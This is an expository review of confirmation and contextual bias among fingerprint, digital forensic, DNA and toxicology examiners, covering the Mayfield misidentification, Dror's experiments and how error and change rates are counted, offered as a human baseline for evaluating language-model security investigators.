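# Confirmation bias in forensic examiners, intelligence analysts and security analysts as a baseline for language-model investigators

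## What the biases are and how a failure rate is measured

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists first studied it in volunteers solving puzzles, and later in people whose job is to examine evidence, such as fingerprint examiners. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of the same work, so the human experiments also provide a baseline for judging them.

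Suppose a company suspects an employee of copying its customer list onto a USB stick. A digital forensic examiner, who reconstructs events from the traces they leave on computers, receives the laptop's logs and a note mentioning that the employee has confessed. A language model receives the same material. The confession is false and was given under pressure. The logs show that a USB stick was inserted at 18:40, but not which files, if any, were copied onto it. An examiner or a model that concludes from these logs that the employee copied the list has failed. How much the model's failure matters depends on how often trained people fail in the same way. A model that fails one time in ten improves on present practice if they fail one time in five, but makes things worse if they almost never fail. Using measured human failures to judge how well the model should do therefore requires two rates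 that count the same thing, and obtaining them is most of the difficulty.

### Who examines what

A forensic examiner compares a trace from a crime scene with a sample of known origin. For fingerprints, the trace is a latent print, which is a print left by accident and often smudged or partial. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes how the examiner decides whether the latent print has enough detail to be worth comparing, then sets it beside a suspect's print and reports an individualization (same finger), an exclusion (different finger) or an inconclusive result. No rule fixes how much similarity is enough. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) points out that examiners take no measurements and decide entirely in their heads. They also tend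 to know things about the case. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that fingerprint experts see information about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

An intelligence analyst tries to establish what a foreign state or an armed group is doing or is about to do. The evidence includes intercepted messages, satellite photographs, newspapers, and reports from agents, some more honest than others. The people under study have good reason to mislead the analyst, and some are skilled at it. The analyst's conclusion is usually a judgement of likelihood, such as "an attack this month is unlikely", which is hard to score, and the truth may come out years later or never.

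A security analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks. Detection software raises alerts, tens of thousands a day in a large operation, and nearly all of them concern legitimate activity that matches a suspicious pattern. In alert triage, the first-line analyst looks at the surrounding activity and either closes the alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, stress that wrongly closing an alert is much worse than escalating one needlessly. A needless escalation takes some of a colleague's time, but a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again, and the attack behind it continues.

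A language-model investigator is a language model, usually with search tools, that examines logs or files and reaches a verdict about what happened. In the test that Tsegai and colleagues built, the model starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the security records, count alerts over a period, look for unusual spikes, and identify machines. The set-ups allow between three and fifteen tool calls per alert, after which the model must dismiss or escalate the alert and write a justification. Many of the available measurements come instead from language-model judges, which read a fixed text and return a verdict. These judges don't search, so they can't show confirmation bias in choosing what to look for.

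### Two overlapping biases

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) reserves the term for selectivity that the person does not notice. This excludes a defence lawyer who deliberately assembles only favourable facts, but includes an examiner who favours one side while believing the weighing was fair. The bias does not need a motive, and people show it even over claims in which they have no stake. This motiveless form is the useful one for thinking about language models, because one can look for it without first settling whether a model wants anything.

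The textbook demonstration of confirmation bias is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and must find the rule behind them by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. Most people guess something like "successive even numbers" and try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. If the true rule is "any increasing numbers", these triples all fit, so people keep the wrong guess. Trying 1-2-3 would show that the guess is wrong, because that triple fits the rule but not the guess. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the puzzle to eleven language models and observed the same habit. Instructions adapted from methods for reducing the bias in people raised the average share of rules discovered from 42% to 56%. Nickerson credits Wetherick with an old objection to reading too much into the puzzle,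 which also applies to models: a triple that fits one hypothesis may be an attempt to eliminate another, and the choice of triple alone does not show which was intended.

Contextual bias is a change in a judgement that comes from information with no proper bearing on it. The difficulty is saying what has a proper bearing, and Thompson gives an exact test. Let E be the observed evidence, H the proposition that the two items share a source, A the proposition that they do not, and C some further fact about the case. C is task-relevant if it alters the probability of seeing that evidence under either proposition:

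p(E | H, C) ≠ p(E | H), or p(E | A, C) ≠ p(E | A).

Otherwise C is task-irrelevant, however strongly it suggests guilt. In the USB case, let H be "the employee copied the files" and A be "the employee did not". If the employee copied them, the logs would look the same whether or not a confession followed, and likewise if the employee did not. The confession is therefore irrelevant to reading the logs, though a court may well want to hear about it. A note that the laptop did not record file transfers would be relevant, because it would explain why the logs show none.

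Relevant and irrelevant information are harder to separate in alert triage. A colleague's opinion that the alert is nothing is irrelevant in this sense, but an authorised scan of the company's own servers that afternoon is highly relevant, because it makes a burst of odd requests likely without any attack. If the note about the scan is false, an analyst who relies on it has received bad evidence, which is a different problem from contextual bias.

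The two biases overlap because an irrelevant hint can create an expectation, which then affects how a person interprets the evidence. *Justice at Risk?*, a 2025 study of legal decision-makers, classes contextual bias as a type of confirmation bias. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013), in *The forensic confirmation bias*, use the term in their title to cover the effects of beliefs, expectations, motives and situational context. But each bias can occur without the other. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment with a mock police file in which some participants had to name a likely offender early on. Those participants then searched for and interpreted further evidence in ways that confirmed their choice, though nobody had given them an irrelevant hint. An examiner who hears of a confession, on the other hand, may see the same similarity between two prints but require less similarity to call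 them a match. The difference matters for measurement because an experimenter can add or remove a hint at will, but needs a record of what the person looked for to detect a one-sided search.

Dror distinguishes bias, which pushes errors systematically in one direction, from random noise, which scatters them in both. Lack of skill lowers accuracy even when no hint is present, while bias is the difference the hint makes. Dror argues that experts are as susceptible to bias as novices. Deception alters the evidence itself. An opponent who hides true signs or plants false ones can lead an impartial examiner to a wrong conclusion, so a failure under deception does not by itself show bias.

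### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Researchers can only tell that a verdict is wrong if they know the correct answer, or ground truth, and casework seldom provides it. They therefore give examiners test items whose answers the researchers know but the examiners do not. Forensic scientists call these black-box studies, and *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes them. Tests of language models work the same way, and the answers counted as correct can depend on a convention. For example, Tsegai and colleagues label an alert as an attack if it matches an annotated attack event in the recorded data, and treat all other alerts as harmless.

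Take an invented security analyst who triages 1,000 alerts, of which 20 come from real attacks.

| | Real attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst escalates** | 16 (true positives, TP) | 49 (false positives, FP) |
| **Analyst closes** | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 931 (true negatives, TN) |

Four rates follow from the table.

| Rate | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 16 / 20 = 80% |
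| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 931 / 980 = 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16 / 65 ≈ 25% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |

Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall", and some report its complement, the false-negative rate, which is 20% here. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the analyst. If half the alerts were attacks, the analyst's precision would be 94% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

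Suppose every ticket now carries a note suggesting that the alert is probably harmless, and the analyst responds by escalating only 12 of the attacks and 20 of the harmless alerts. Overall accuracy rises from 94.7% to 97.2%, but the number of missed attacks doubles. A study that reported only accuracy would count the misleading note as an improvement, so studies have to report sensitivity and specificity together.

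The table also has no cell for "inconclusive". Ulery and colleagues count a fingerprint verdict as an error only when it contradicts the known truth, so if an examiner declines to decide on a matching pair, the missed identification isn't counted as an error. A triage test that forces a choice between closing and escalating doesn't allow an undecided answer. Comparing fingerprint and triage error rates without accounting for inconclusive verdicts therefore favors the fingerprint examiners.

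### Inconsistency, bias and error

Repeatability is how often the same examiner gives the same answer to the same evidence on a second occasion. Reproducibility is how often different examiners give the same answer to it. Both can be poor in the absence of any bias. Kassin and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment in which six firearms examiners judged six pairs of bullets twice, once with a suggestive case description and once without. Ten of the 36 judgements changed, yet the description had no significant effect. Anyone who saw only the ten changes might have blamed the description for all of them. (With 36 judgements, admittedly, only a large effect could have reached significance.)

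Language models also give inconsistent verdicts on identical input, even with the setting that controls their randomness at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judge models ten times on identical input, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the material. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a test of models on security incidents, found relatively low variance across most of its task categories for the two models it reran. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined programs that screen add-ons for AI agents for malicious content. Over three runs most overall scores barely moved, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but on one dataset two of the detectors changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the items. Those percentages count any change across three runs. If the runs are independent,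 that measure is exactly one and a half times as large as the disagreement between two runs, so it needs adjusting before it can be compared with a human test-retest figure.

To isolate the effect of a hint, one subtracts the changes that would have happened anyway:

excess change rate = share of verdicts that change when the context changes − share that change when nothing does.

If 10 of 100 verdicts change on plain repetition and 17 of 100 change when a hint comes with the evidence, the excess change rate is 7 points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) applies the same subtraction to language models and calls the result the "excess flip rate". The researchers ran each identical prompt three times to get the baseline, then reworded the judge's instructions without altering their meaning, which changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. Studies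 of people offer fewer such baselines. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier verdicts after hints about a confession or an alibi, but we can't tell how much of that the hints caused without knowing how many verdicts the examiners would have changed with no hint.

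The seven-point difference is also uncertain. If the 10% and the 17% come from two separate sets of 100 independent verdicts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to +16 points, which includes zero. With 1,000 verdicts in each set, it would run from about 4 to 10. A hint that agrees with an examiner's first verdict makes the examiner less likely to change it, so the excess change rate can be zero or negative even when the hint biases the examiner. A good study therefore also reports how many of the changes were in the direction of the hint.

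A changed verdict may be a correction. Ulery and colleagues had examiners look again, about seven months later, at 226 matching pairs they had wrongly excluded. The examiners repeated the mistake on 68. Of the other 158 verdicts, 47 became correct identifications and the rest became "inconclusive" or "no value". A verdict can also be stable and wrong. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), one model called every alert benign whatever evidence it received. Its verdicts were perfectly repeatable and no hint could have changed them, but it missed every attack. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) notes that its own flip rates measure stability, not correctness. Where the ground truth is available, a study should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

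Bias can do harm even when it changes an examiner's conclusion from wrong to right. When a suspect is guilty, an examiner who hears of the confession and lowers the threshold for a match will be right more often. But the court then hears the confession twice, once directly and once through its influence on the fingerprint evidence. Thompson estimates the harm with a model that he fitted to data from real examiners. He divides the rate of true identifications by the rate of false ones to find how many times more often an examiner reports a match when the prints share a source than when they do not. The ratio is about 500 at the threshold the examiners used in the test, but drops to about 39 if they lower the threshold by one standard deviation of the similarity they perceive between non-matching prints.

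## Fingerprint examiners shown the same prints twice

In March 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two years later, researchers used the FBI's mistake as a misleading hint in an experiment on working fingerprint examiners. The 17% mentioned above, which people often quote as the rate at which context changes an expert's mind, comes from 24 decisions in a second experiment that year.

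### The Mayfield case

Bombs on trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van, recovered a fingerprint from the bag and sent a digital image of it to the FBI through Interpol. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes who examined the print and what each of them knew.

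| Date | Who | Earlier verdicts known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | First FBI examiner | None | Match |
| 19 March | Second FBI examiner, as verifier | The first examiner's match | Match |
| 19 March | Unit chief | Both matches | Agreed, without a full examination |
| 19 May | Expert appointed by the court | The FBI's match | Match |

The first examiner searched a database holding the prints of more than 47 million people. The software returned 20 candidates from the criminal file and ranked Mayfield's print fourth. When it seemed to match, the examiner stopped comparing the others, which was normal practice. The examiner knew that the case concerned the bombings, but knew nothing about the candidate except an FBI number and which finger had made the print. The unit chief looked at the two prints on the screen during the comparison and said they looked good, so the examiner did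 not reach the first verdict entirely alone.

At least two other colleagues looked at the comparison informally. One decided it was too difficult for the time available. The other saw clear details in the upper left of the print that Mayfield's finger lacked, and may have mentioned this in passing. On 13 April the Spanish police laboratory reported a negative result. Two days later the FBI examiners said they were "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, the day the court's expert agreed with the FBI, the Spanish police announced that the print came from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

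The FBI laboratory then changed its conclusion twice more. Four senior examiners re-examined the print overnight and declared it of "no value", meaning too poor to use. Three weeks later, with better photographs from Madrid, an FBI examiner found 18 points of agreement between the same print and Daoud's finger.

The Inspector General attributed the original error first to bad luck. Ten features of the print lay in nearly the same arrangement on both men's fingers, and a search of such a large database tends to find near-matches. But the examiners also reasoned backwards. After finding the ten points, they began to see further features in unclear parts of the print because Mayfield's finger had them there. They explained away the upper left portion as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. This was confirmation bias in the strict sense,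 and it occurred without any irrelevant information about the suspect.

Mayfield is a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. According to the Inspector General's chronology, the examiners learned of his religion only after they had made and verified the match. Many accounts nevertheless treat the case as one of prejudice, and Kassin and colleagues write that the examiners had contextual information that made them suspicious of their target. The chronology is inconsistent with that explanation for the identification itself. The examiners did know of his religion by the time of the Spanish objection, and one admitted that the laboratory might have revisited the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that the facts about Mayfield's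 background probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the laboratory's overconfidence did.

It is harder to tell whether the first verdict swayed the verifier. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that it had, but the verifier declined an interview and did not have to record any reasoning. The Inspector General also gave weight to the court's expert, who reached the same conclusion without any pressure to agree with an FBI colleague. But the expert was asked to review the FBI's identification and so already knew what it was, which weakens that argument.

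### The two experiments of 2006

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wanted to know whether examiners would reverse their own past verdicts if they were given the same prints with different information about the case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, his collaborator David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they would not.

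Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) tested five examiners without their knowledge. Each examiner received a pair of prints they had declared a match about five years earlier, but was falsely told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. The examiners could use their normal laboratory facilities. According to The Psychologist, one still called the pair a match, three now said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

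Four of Dror's five examiners changed their decisions, which is 80%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 99%. The experiment had no control trials, but a later repeat test by Ulery and colleagues is a rough substitute. Examiners in that test saw old prints again with no hint and changed about 11% of their matches. If each of Dror's examiners had had an 11% chance of changing, four or more would have changed in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The rate was 31% for comparisons that examiners rated difficult, and at that rate four or more would still change only about 3% of the time. So the hint very probably had an effect, even though the experiment was small.

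It is less clear what kind of effect this was. By Thompson's test, the hint would have been relevant if it were true. A pair of prints that the FBI had wrongly matched must look unusually alike despite coming from different fingers, so close similarity would be weaker evidence of a match than usual. An examiner who believed the story had a good reason to require more evidence before declaring a match. Because the story was false, the study partly tested how experts respond to false information from a trusted source.

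The second experiment avoided this problem. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six experienced examiners eight pairs of prints each from their own past work, again disguised as ordinary casework. The examiners had earlier called half the pairs matches and half exclusions. Half the pairs came with a hint that contradicted the earlier verdict. For prints they had excluded, examiners were told that the suspect had confessed, and for prints they had matched, that the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime. Both hints were task-irrelevant. The other pairs had no hint and served as the control.

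| | Trials | Changed verdicts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hint | 24 | 4 | 16.7% | 5% to 37% |
| Without hint | 24 | 2 | 8.3% | 1% to 27% |

The excess change rate is therefore 8.3 percentage points, half the famous figure, with an interval from about −12 to +28. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the decisions as independent when they came from only six people. If the hints had no effect and the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 trials, four or more would have been in the hinted trials one time in three. An experiment would need about 240 trials in each condition, ten times as many as Dror and Charlton had, to detect an excess of this size four times in five.

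The 17% is best read as evidence that experienced examiners sometimes reverse their own decisions, as they also did in the control trials. It cannot serve as an estimate of how often irrelevant context misleads them.

### Accuracy and repeatability without hints

In 2011 the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research company, published the first large test of fingerprint examiners. The 169 participants each judged about 100 pairs drawn from a pool of 744, which included deliberately difficult non-matching pairs found by database search. Ulery and colleagues report that examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons of non-matching prints, six errors in all. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared, and 85% of them made at least one such error. Totals in Luby and Kadane's *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025)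 show that examiners reached no conclusion on 63% of matching and 29% of non-matching presentations, counting both inconclusive comparisons and prints they judged to be of no value.

About seven months later, 72 of the examiners took the repeat test. Each received 25 pairs from the first round, without any case information and without being told that they had seen the pairs before. They repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changes were to or from an inconclusive answer, but some were reversals. Of 265 correct matches, 20 became "no conclusion" and 9 became exclusions. The researchers could retest only four of the six false matches, and no examiner repeated one. Examiners also made no new false matches on 645 repeated non-matching pairs.

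If examiners change about 10% of their verdicts without any hint, a set of 24 verdicts, as in Dror and Charlton's 2006 experiment, would contain four or more changes roughly one time in five. The comparison is loose, because the prints and examiners differed and the delays were longer in the 2006 experiment, but it agrees with their control trials.

The Mayfield case exposed the danger that a bigger database will turn up closer non-matches. The newest large study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), addresses this danger by using prints found by the FBI's current search system. Its 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 2,830 of these on matching pairs and 11,394 on non-matching pairs.

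| Response | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that the larger database raised the rate of false matches. But false matches are so rare that the rate depends heavily on who takes part. One participant made most of them, so leaving that person out would cut the 0.2% rate by more than half. With 156 examiners, the study provides little evidence of how many such people work in crime laboratories.

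In both studies, no two examiners made the same false match. On the six pairs that someone falsely matched in 2011, other examiners gave 143 exclusions and inconclusive answers. In the Mayfield case, two FBI examiners, their unit chief and an outside expert all accepted the same false match. Examiners in the studies worked alone, whereas everyone after the first in the Mayfield case knew of an earlier match. This contrast makes influence between examiners more plausible than the Inspector General allowed, but it does not prove it. The Mayfield print was also exceptionally misleading, and we know about the case because the later checks failed.

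None of these rates transfers directly to casework. Most participants in the 2011 study were volunteers who knew they were taking a test, and their answers did not go through the checks that a laboratory applies before reporting a match. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) rejects the claim that such studies establish how well a whole discipline performs, a claim the FBI's laboratory has made to American judges about firearms examiners.

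### What to do with "inconclusive"

The published error rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. For every 1,000 matching pairs in the 2025 study, examiners set aside 158 because the latent print had no value, matched 626 (a), called 175 inconclusive (b) and excluded 42 (c). These add up to 1,001 because of rounding. The table shows the false-negative rate under three counting conventions, together with the rates that Luby and Kadane calculated for the 2011 study.

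| Inconclusive answers count as | Formula | 2025 study | 2011 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | c / (a + b + c) | 42 / 843 = 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Excluded from the count | c / (a + c) | 42 / 668 = 6.3% | 14.2% |
| Wrong | (b + c) / (a + b + c) | 217 / 843 = 25.7% | 55% |

The corresponding false-positive rates for non-matching pairs are 0.2%, 0.3% and 16% in the 2025 study, and 0.1%, 0.2% and 21% in the 2011 study. The same answers can therefore support a claim that examiners are nearly perfect or that they fail on a large share of the prints.

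Researchers disagree about whether to count inconclusive answers as errors. Dror and Nicholas Scurich are among those who treat them as potential errors. They have a case because an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would otherwise have an error rate of zero. If every other examiner correctly matches a pair, one who answers "inconclusive" has missed something. Examiners who know they are being tested also have a reason to avoid firm answers, which could make published error rates lower than those in real work.

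Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argue that researchers may leave inconclusive answers out of error rates. An inconclusive answer makes no false claim, and it is the best answer when a smudged print contains too little detail. Scoring it as wrong would punish good judgement and let a study's designers raise the error rate by choosing worse prints. Researchers also can't check whether an inconclusive answer was correct, because they know which finger made each print but not whether the print has enough detail to show it.

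Leaving out inconclusive answers can also produce odd error rates. Luby and Kadane recalculated the rates from a study of bullet comparisons in which some examiners never excluded a bullet based on its individual markings, possibly because their laboratories forbid it. Every conclusive answer these examiners gave on non-matching bullets was a false match. Their false-positive rate is 0.4% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 100% if they are left out.

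Luby and Kadane propose a compromise based on where the inconclusive answers fall. Suppose a quarter of all answers in a study are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners gave nothing else while the other six always decided, the examiners are responsible. If all eight declined on the same one of four prints, the print is. Real data lie in between, so they compare how much the inconclusive rate varies among examiners with how much it varies among prints:

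share attributed to examiners = variance among examiners / (variance among examiners + variance among prints).

In the 2011 fingerprint study, the share of inconclusive answers attributed to examiners rather than to the prints is 6.5% on matching pairs and 15.5% on non-matching pairs. Counting 6.5% of the inconclusive answers as errors would raise the false-negative rate from 7.5% to roughly 11%. In the bullet study, the shares are much higher, at 53% and 74% among examiners who made exclusions from individual markings. However, if all examiners are too cautious about the same prints, the method wrongly attributes their inconclusive answers to the prints.

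It is usually better to keep "inconclusive" as a separate outcome and publish all the counts. Nearly all the results behind a false-positive rate of 21% were inconclusive, but the rate implies that examiners would incriminate a fifth of innocent suspects. A false-negative rate of 5% doesn't show that examiners identified only 63% of the matching pairs.

### Novices, experts and a null result

Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, tested the effect of removing context rather than adding it. They gave fingerprint examiners and students a mock case with all of its details, none of them, or all but the task-irrelevant ones. Participants then compared matching and non-matching fingerprints and shoe prints. Neither withholding all the details nor removing only the irrelevant ones affected their judgements.

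The examiners were better than the students at both matching and excluding fingerprints, so students are a poor substitute for examiners. The examiners were no better with shoe prints, so their skill evidently does not extend even to a similar kind of pattern comparison, and they are a poor substitute for other specialists. The result does not settle whether experts resist bias better than novices do, because neither group showed any bias.

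This null result does not conflict with the second experiment of 2006, whose interval for the excess change rate already included zero. The designs also differ in ways that could matter. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, each hint contradicted a verdict the examiner had already given, and the examiners believed they were doing real work. Removing the details of a mock case may remove very little pressure. But the Pena experiment is a reason to doubt that all irrelevant information, however little, noticeably changes what examiners conclude. The effect probably depends on how strongly the information points one way and on how ambiguous the prints are.

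### Why difficult prints leave more room

Examiners are least consistent on the prints they find hard. Ulery and colleagues asked them to rate the difficulty of each comparison and then checked how often they reached the same verdict when shown the same prints again.

| | Same examiner repeats a match | Another examiner agrees with a match | Same examiner repeats an exclusion | Another examiner agrees with an exclusion |
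|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to medium | 92% | 85% | 88% | 77% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

Examiners reversed themselves mainly on pairs they had initially disagreed about. Of 389 matching pairs in the repeat test, examiners had at first agreed unanimously on 257 about whether to declare a match. They later reversed decisions on only 2 of those pairs, but on 44 of the other 132. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute such disagreements to image quality and to each examiner's own threshold for how much similarity is enough.

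A simple model shows why a hint should matter most on the same prints. Suppose an examiner's impression of how similar two prints are varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve, and that the examiner declares a match whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Now let a hint of innocence raise that threshold by half a standard deviation. For a pair that the examiner matched the first time, the chance of a different verdict the second time is:

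| Average similarity of the pair | No hint | With hint | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the usual threshold | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| One standard deviation above it | 16% | 31% | 15 points |
| Three standard deviations above it | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |

The hint is equally strong in every row, but it changes many verdicts on borderline pairs and almost none on clear ones. An experiment with mostly clear prints can therefore show no effect even if its hints shift every examiner's threshold. An experiment with only borderline prints will show many changed verdicts, but a large share of those would have changed without the hint. A figure such as 17% depends on the mixture of prints as much as on the examiners.

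In the model, a hint changes only how much similarity an examiner requires. When a print is poor, an expectation may also change what the examiner sees. A clear ridge ending looks the same whatever the examiner believes about the suspect, but a smudge can look like a ridge that ends or one that splits in two. The FBI's examiners used Mayfield's print to interpret such smudges. The Inspector General therefore recommended that examiners record the features they see in the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's.

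## Digital forensics and other laboratory disciplines

A digital forensic examiner receives a copy of a whole computer and has to find the evidence before judging it, usually among thousands of irrelevant files, whereas a fingerprint examiner starts with two prints to compare. Expectations can therefore affect where the digital examiner looks and when they stop looking, as well as how they interpret the results. A language-model investigator with search tools does much the same job, so an experiment on digital examiners is a closer baseline for it than any fingerprint study.

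### Fifty-three examiners and one computer

Nina Sunde, of the Norwegian Police University College, and Itiel Dror published that experiment in 2021. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries, mainly Norway, the same 3-gigabyte evidence file. The file resembled the contents of an ordinary work computer, with documents, e-mail, chats and browsing history. In the scenario, someone had leaked confidential information. According to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*, the examiners had four to five hours to analyse the file and write a report.

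All four groups, which averaged 13 examiners each, read that scenario, and three also received information about the suspect. Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 chosen traces each examiner had found. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* describes the results.

| Group | Extra information | Traces found |
|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Facts suggesting that the suspect was innocent | Fewest |
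| Control | None | More than the innocence group |
| Strong guilt | The suspect had confessed | About the same as the control group |
| Weak guilt | The suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute | Significantly more |

None of the traces was complex, but no examiner found all 11. Fourteen examiners found one to four, 35 found five to eight, and the best four found eight to ten.

Forensic Magazine reports a statistically significant difference only for the weak-guilt group. Sunde and Dror also describe the innocence group as biased towards finding fewer traces. That result is more worrying, because the court gets no sign that an examiner has missed a trace, but the evidence for it is weaker. Groups of this size can reveal only large effects. The results above imply that individual counts varied by about two traces around an average of five or six, so two groups of 13 would have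 to differ by about 1.6 traces for the difference to be significant.

Sunde and Dror concluded that the confession did not lead examiners to find more than they would have found without it, although one would expect a confession to influence them more than a wage dispute does. Perhaps an examiner who believes the case is solved stops searching sooner, while one with a vague suspicion keeps going. The control group was also not entirely neutral, since its members knew about the leak and were examining a suspect's computer. Or the confession may have had a modest effect that the groups were too small to reveal. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

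All 11 traces were present, so a higher count was a better result. The hint of weak guilt raised the examiners' sensitivity. The counts don't measure specificity, meaning whether suspicious examiners also read guilt into harmless files. A language-model test that copies this design should therefore include innocent files that look suspicious and count how many the model reports as evidence.

Sunde and Dror examined what the examiners observed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded. They reported an effect of context on observations. Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, describes low agreement at all three levels, even between examiners who had received identical information. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 is strong and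 anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest scores were 0.51, for observations in the strong-guilt group, and 0.44, for observations in the innocence group.

These disagreements limit the experiment's use as a human baseline. A model that found seven of the 11 traces would beat the average examiner but find fewer than several individuals did. If it were compared with one examiner's report, the result would depend mostly on which examiner the researchers had picked. It is also hard to pick a good examiner in advance. NIST, the American standards institute, tested digital examiners' accuracy and asked about their laboratories, education and experience. According to Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners*, the only attribute associated with better scores was completing a certification programme.

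### DNA, drug tests and autopsies

A sample containing DNA from several people needs a good deal of interpretation, despite DNA analysis's reputation for objectivity. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian used such a mixture from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had testified against another man in return for a lighter sentence, and the laboratory had concluded that it could not exclude this man as a contributor to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian showed the same material to 17 other examiners without mentioning the testimony. Curley, Munro and colleagues report in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that 12 excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the laboratory.

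Dror and Hampikian's experiment, which people often cite as proof that context biases DNA examiners, compares one laboratory's result with those of 17 examiners, because only that laboratory had judged the mixture knowing about the testimony. One of the 17 reached the laboratory's conclusion without hearing about the testimony, and the laboratory might have done so too. If Dror and Hampikian chose the case because its result looked doubtful, most new examiners would have disagreed with that result whatever had caused it. DNA examiners also disagree without any such prompting. In the MIX13 test, 108 laboratories interpreted the same five mock cases, and their interpretations varied significantly.

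Toxicologists can often apply a numerical rule, which ought to leave less room for bias. Hamnett and Dror (2020) tested this with 58 forensic science students in *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*. In an opiate screening test, a blood sample that scores below a cut-off of 0.63 may contain opiates and needs a confirming test, while one that scores above it is negative. All the students saw the same scores for five deaths, but 26 also read a line about each case.

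On the four clear-cut samples, between 6% and 12.5% of the students without case information gave a wrong answer, compared with 15% to 19% of those with it. The remaining sample scored 0.67, just within the negative range, and its note described a known drug user found near a needle and syringe. Correct answers fell from 70% without the note to 59% with it, and "unsure" answers fell from 21% to 11%, so the note seems to have made some students more confident of the wrong answer. There were few students, however, so the 95% interval for the change in correct answers runs from a fall of about 35 points to a rise of about 14.

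The students also made more mistakes when the note agreed with the number. A hint that pushes people towards the right answer should reduce errors, so bias cannot explain this. Hamnett and Dror suggest that the extra reading made the task more demanding. The same could happen to a language model given a longer prompt. Experiments on bias should therefore include an equally long but neutral note in the control condition.

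In a second experiment, 53 students from the same course chose which drugs to test for in each of five deaths. All the students read the same circumstances for each death, but some also learned the person's age and ethnicity. These students tended to choose medicinal drugs for older people and drugs of abuse for younger ones. This task resembles a digital examiner's search more than the cut-off task does, because a laboratory finds only the drugs it tests for. Such choices can also reinforce themselves, since a laboratory that tests only young people for a drug will find only young users and take this as confirmation of its policy. The British forensic regulator's *Contextual bias in forensic toxicology* (2019) concerns a real post-mortem case in which a laboratory used case information to decide what to test for.

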